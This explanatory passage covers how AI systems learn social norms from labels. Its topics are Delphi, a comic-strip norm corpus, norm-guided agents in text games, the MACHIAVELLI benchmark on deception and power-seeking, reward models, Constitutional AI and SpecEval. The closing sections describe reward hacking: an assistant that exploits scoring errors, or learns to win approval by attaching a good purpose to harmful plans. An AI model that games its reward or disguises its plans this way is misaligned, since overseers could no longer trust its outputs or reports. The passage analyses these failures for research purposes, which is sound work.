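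Some of their criticism concerns the labels. Delphi classifies drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and drinking coffee as something you shouldn't do if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule. A question such as "should I do my homework?" can be about what someone wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require. The word "unacceptable" on an annotation form had the same ambiguities.

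In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981. Its researchers publish the most common answers by country and don't intend to tell anyone what to believe.

The comparison shows that describing opinion is possible, but Delphi doesn't describe it the way a survey does. A survey report includes whom the researchers asked and what share gave each answer, while Delphi just answers "it's rude". The reply would be much stronger if Delphi answered "about 70% of American crowd workers would call this rude", but training on single verdicts without the agreement estimates made that kind of answer hard to produce.

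A sociologist can predict that a village will condemn divorce without condemning it, so Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that any prediction of a moral judgement is a prescription. Their objection is stronger when a prediction determines what a system does, as in one of the Delphi team's experiments. The team had another language model write five possible next sentences for a story, and used Delphi to choose the one with the best moral score. Choosing a sentence this way applies a standard, even if the standard came from a description of opinion. Human raters scored the finished stories' effects on their characters at 64.2, compared with 51.0 when a program that detects positive emotion made the choice. Language quality was about the same.

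The research later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in 2025.

### Labels from a children's comic

In *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly in the same everyday situations. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, realised that the characters' names could serve as labels. They took 1,387 sentences published between 1995 and 2017, labelled Gallant's actions as normative and Goofus's as non-normative, and replaced the names with pronouns.

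The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, was right 90.8% of the time on sentences it hadn't seen, while twenty people averaged 81.8%. BERT had trained on half the comics and the people hadn't, so its higher score doesn't show that it understood manners better. The participants also followed a procedure that asked whether behaviour would be *surprising*, and bad behaviour can be unsurprising, as when a child leaves his toys on the stairs.

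The team also tested classifiers on plot summaries from a 1920s guide for writers and from science fiction. They first removed items on which annotators disagreed, leaving 555 of 900 from the guide and 445 of 800 from science fiction. The later paper on game-playing agents cites accuracies of 83% and 85% on this kind of material, but these figures cover only the clearer cases, and an agent can't skip the unclear ones.

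*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) extended the corpus. It kept the same number of sentences but added pictures and a label for the principle involved, such as being responsible, to 819 of them. A text classifier reached 94% accuracy on the good and bad labels. A program that detects positive or negative emotion reached only 62%, so the classifier wasn't just recognising cheerful sentences. Some cases remained hard. For example, a boy who says "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry." has done something wrong and is now putting it right, but the scheme allows only one label.

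People agreed less about principles. Three annotators chose from 27 principles for each picture, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.54. The team found that annotators often picked different principles that all fitted. The team then had GPT-4o choose two principles for each example, running it five times and keeping the most frequent answers. In a check of 100 examples, people accepted at least one of the two 93% of the time, but both only 61% of the time. Checking a model's suggestion is easier than choosing from 27 principles, however. Using GPT-4o made the training labels more consistent but didn't settle which principle mattered most.

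### Steering an agent in a game

Frazier and colleagues suggested that a classifier like theirs could steer an agent, a program that chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent rewarded only for completing its task will learn to be rude or violent whenever that is quicker. A method called policy shaping lets a second source of judgement adjust the agent's choices.

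Suppose a superhero in a game needs information and can either beat an informant or ask him politely. Through training on the task, the agent has learned to prefer beating him because it takes fewer steps. The simplest way to combine its preferences with a classifier's scores is to multiply them, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

| | Beat the informant | Ask the informant |
|---|---|---|
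| Preference from the task | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Acceptability, good classifier | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| **Final probability** | **0.31** | **0.69** |
| Acceptability, poor classifier | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| **Final probability** | **0.73** | **0.27** |

The poor classifier still ranks the two actions correctly, so it would score 100% on a test that only required picking the better one. But the task favours the beating by four to one, and the classifier favours asking by only three to two. To change the agent's usual choice, the classifier has to favour the acceptable action by a wider margin than the task favours the other one, and accuracy doesn't measure that margin.

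In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tested the comic-trained classifier in three small text games. Two versions of the agent multiplied the task reward by the classifier's output, and a third used policy shaping.

| Game | The conflict | Agent trained on the task alone | Agents with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
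| Getting ready for a team sport | Helping is optional and costs no reward | Mostly ignored optional actions | Two of the three spent about 40% of their actions on them |
| Stopping a bank robbery | The violent route is shorter | Preferred the violent route | Two nearly always took the peaceful route, and the policy-shaping agent usually did |
| Stamping forms in a post office | Each act of help costs the reward for one form | Almost never helped | Only the policy-shaping agent helped much, and it earned about 40% of the highest score |

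The robbery game gives the clearest evidence that the classifier changed behaviour. The 40% in the sports game is hard to interpret because the written definition of a "normative" action covers nearly everything outside the task, which would include annoying a teammate. In the post office game, all three versions of the agent used the same classifier, but two still ignored the customers, which shows that an agent can have access to a norm without acting on it.

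The way they combined the rewards may partly explain this. If helping a customer earns no task reward, multiplying by a high acceptability score still gives zero. Policy shaping avoids that problem, but the team multiplied raw network scores, which can be negative, instead of probabilities as in the worked example. An action that scores −2 for the task and −1.5 for acceptability gets +3, so the agent could come to favour an action that scored badly on both.

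The classifier's scores also seem to reflect little of what happened in the games. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and the table shows the classifier's average scores for some of them.

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
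| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On average, the classifier rated walking south as worse than shooting people. Using its acceptability scores for the informant, the agent in the worked example would choose the beating 76% of the time. A classifier that is about 90% accurate on comics can be nearly useless for a particular choice, because children's comics contain few informants and the wording of a description affects its score.

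The team tested the effect of wording by training an agent in the robbery game separately on each set of descriptions, keeping the actions and their effects the same. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier got some labels backwards, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions.

### Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI

Two larger benchmarks followed. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which they had labelled thousands of morally significant events, from theft to kindness. Agents are rewarded for progress in the game, and the labels are used separately to measure how much harm they do. The benchmark therefore measures behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an agent's judgements of other people's actions. The team used a classifier trained on ETHICS to discourage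 actions it classified as immoral, and found that agents did less harm without making less progress.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) used a small version of Delphi in the same games. Consulting Delphi before every move took up to five times as long as using the paper's own agent, GALAD, which learned to propose acceptable actions. GALAD improved task performance by 4% and reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with earlier methods. These results suggest that part of the knowledge of a judge such as Delphi can be built into an agent, which then needs less supervision at each step. The improvements also depend on the judge being right, because if the agent learns never to propose a harmless action, nobody has a chance to notice the mistake.

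MACHIAVELLI, released in 2023 by Alexander Pan and colleagues, measures deception, power-seeking and other harmful behaviour in 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, which together contain more than half a million scenes. Agents trained for reward tended to behave worse, though instructions and other forms of steering improved the balance between success and harm. Language models labelled the scenes, and the team reports that they were more accurate than human annotators. But GPT-4 both labelled scenes and played the games, so mistakes it made in both roles could go unnoticed.

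In all these games, software lists or reports the agent's actions in words. Outside a game, a system may first have to work out what happened, as with the woman in the bakery. The agents are also small or old by current standards. The experiments are useful mainly for showing how labels can affect choices, and they provide little evidence about how often current agents do harm.

### How comparisons become a reward

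Modern assistants usually learn from judgements of whole answers. People find it hard to give an answer a consistent score, so developers often show them two and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred answers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the comparisons.

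Suppose a user asks for a message to a landlord who hasn't repaired the heating. One draft is blunt and the other is polite, and 60% of annotators prefer the polite one. To fit this split, the polite draft's score must be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the blunt draft's. The scores don't record why the other 40% preferred the blunt draft.

Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal assistant would give each answer y a probability of

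π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is its original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result if the assistant was originally equally likely to write either draft.

| Penalty (β) | Polite draft | Blunt draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

The reward model represents the 60/40 split correctly in every row, yet with a weak penalty the assistant still writes the polite draft almost every time. Soft labels preserve disagreement in the reward, but optimisation can remove it from the assistant's behaviour. This may not matter much for one user writing to one landlord, but an assistant that writes millions of messages could make a slight majority preference look like a universal norm.

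### Where norm labels can enter

Comparisons are only one way to use a norm label. The table shows four, again using the message to the landlord.

| Use | What people supply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A message that people in the group find acceptable | The assistant learns to write similar ones |
| Reward | A choice between two messages | The assistant learns to write what the reward model scores highly |
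| Written rule | "Be firm, but don't insult the other person" | A model applies the rule to the assistant's drafts |
| Test | Verdicts on messages the assistant has written | Developers find out whether it follows the norm |

A few careful labels are most safely used as examples for the assistant to imitate, because it then mostly stays close to what people wrote. But examples don't show it what to avoid, and they cover few situations. Training with rewards can teach it about mistakes in its own drafts, as Worley wanted, but also encourages it to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

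The question people answered also matters. A reward built from factual labels, such as whether a message contains a complaint, could punish too many acceptable messages, as models trained on such labels did in the dress-code experiment.

NormGenesis and NORMCRAFT trained models on norms and then examined what the models wrote, but the models gave up nothing by following the norms. Neither study shows what a model would do in a situation like the one in the post office, where helping a customer means failing at part of the task.

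### Rules applied by a model

In 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, which replaces many human labels with written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then uses them to compare pairs of answers. These comparisons train a reward model, as human choices would. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec are now long public documents about how an assistant should behave.

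With this method, the people who write the document decide on the norm, and a model decides whether a particular answer breaks it. This is much cheaper than asking people about every answer, and outsiders can read and dispute the rules, which they can't do with a reward model's scores. But "insult" is as vague as "short" was in the dress code. How a model interprets it will depend on its earlier training, and readers may not be able to tell that interpretation from the published rule.

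A rule can also fail to affect behaviour. SpecEval, a 2025 study by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested whether models follow the rules in their developers' documents. It divided the documents into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, it found that compliance differed by up to 20% between developers.

The judges included each developer's own models, so this is a test of consistency. If a company's model writes an answer and then judges that it breaks the company's rule, at least one of the answer and the verdict is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model may misread the rule in the same way when it writes and when it judges. Comparing developers is also difficult, because one company's vague promises are easier to meet than another's precise ones.

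A model can also show the opposite result, judging well but behaving badly. It might recognise an insulting message when asked about it and still write one because the user wants it or because sharp messages scored well in training. More labels for recognising insults wouldn't help much with this. In NormGym, though, the main difficulty seemed to be discovering the norm. A team needs to test recognition and behaviour on the same norm to find out which problem it has.

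### How optimisation finds labelling errors

A few bad labels do limited harm in a test. A reward model that wrongly approves 1% of an assistant's drafts could still be up to 99% accurate on them. But an assistant that searches for the highest score doesn't choose drafts at random, so it may pick the wrongly approved ones more than 1% of the time.

Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of being unacceptable but mistakenly scored higher than any acceptable draft would be. If the assistant writes n drafts and sends the one with the highest score, the chance that it sends one of these unacceptable drafts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

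| Drafts compared | Chance of sending an unacceptable one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The labels are the same in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. Many real errors will inflate scores only slightly, but the effect is in the same direction. Training has a similar effect to writing more drafts, because the assistant gradually learns which kinds of answer score well, including those that score well by mistake.

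Delphi can judge a terrible act acceptable when "if it creates jobs" is added to the description. An assistant that describes its own plans, as a language model does, might learn to win approval by adding a good purpose to each one. It could do this without intending to deceive, because training would reinforce the descriptions that won approval. In the robbery game, the wording of the descriptions altered the agent's behaviour even though crowd workers wrote them and the agent couldn't change them.

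A stronger penalty for moving away from the original behaviour reduces the problem but also limits what the assistant can learn from correct labels. Using several reward models helps only where their mistakes differ. Developers can also ask people to label the assistant's highest-scoring answers during training and add the corrections to the data. Labelling a random sample of drafts would find far fewer mistakes. In the example above, 100 random drafts would include about one of the bad ones, while the 100 highest-scoring drafts out of 10,000 would probably be almost all bad.
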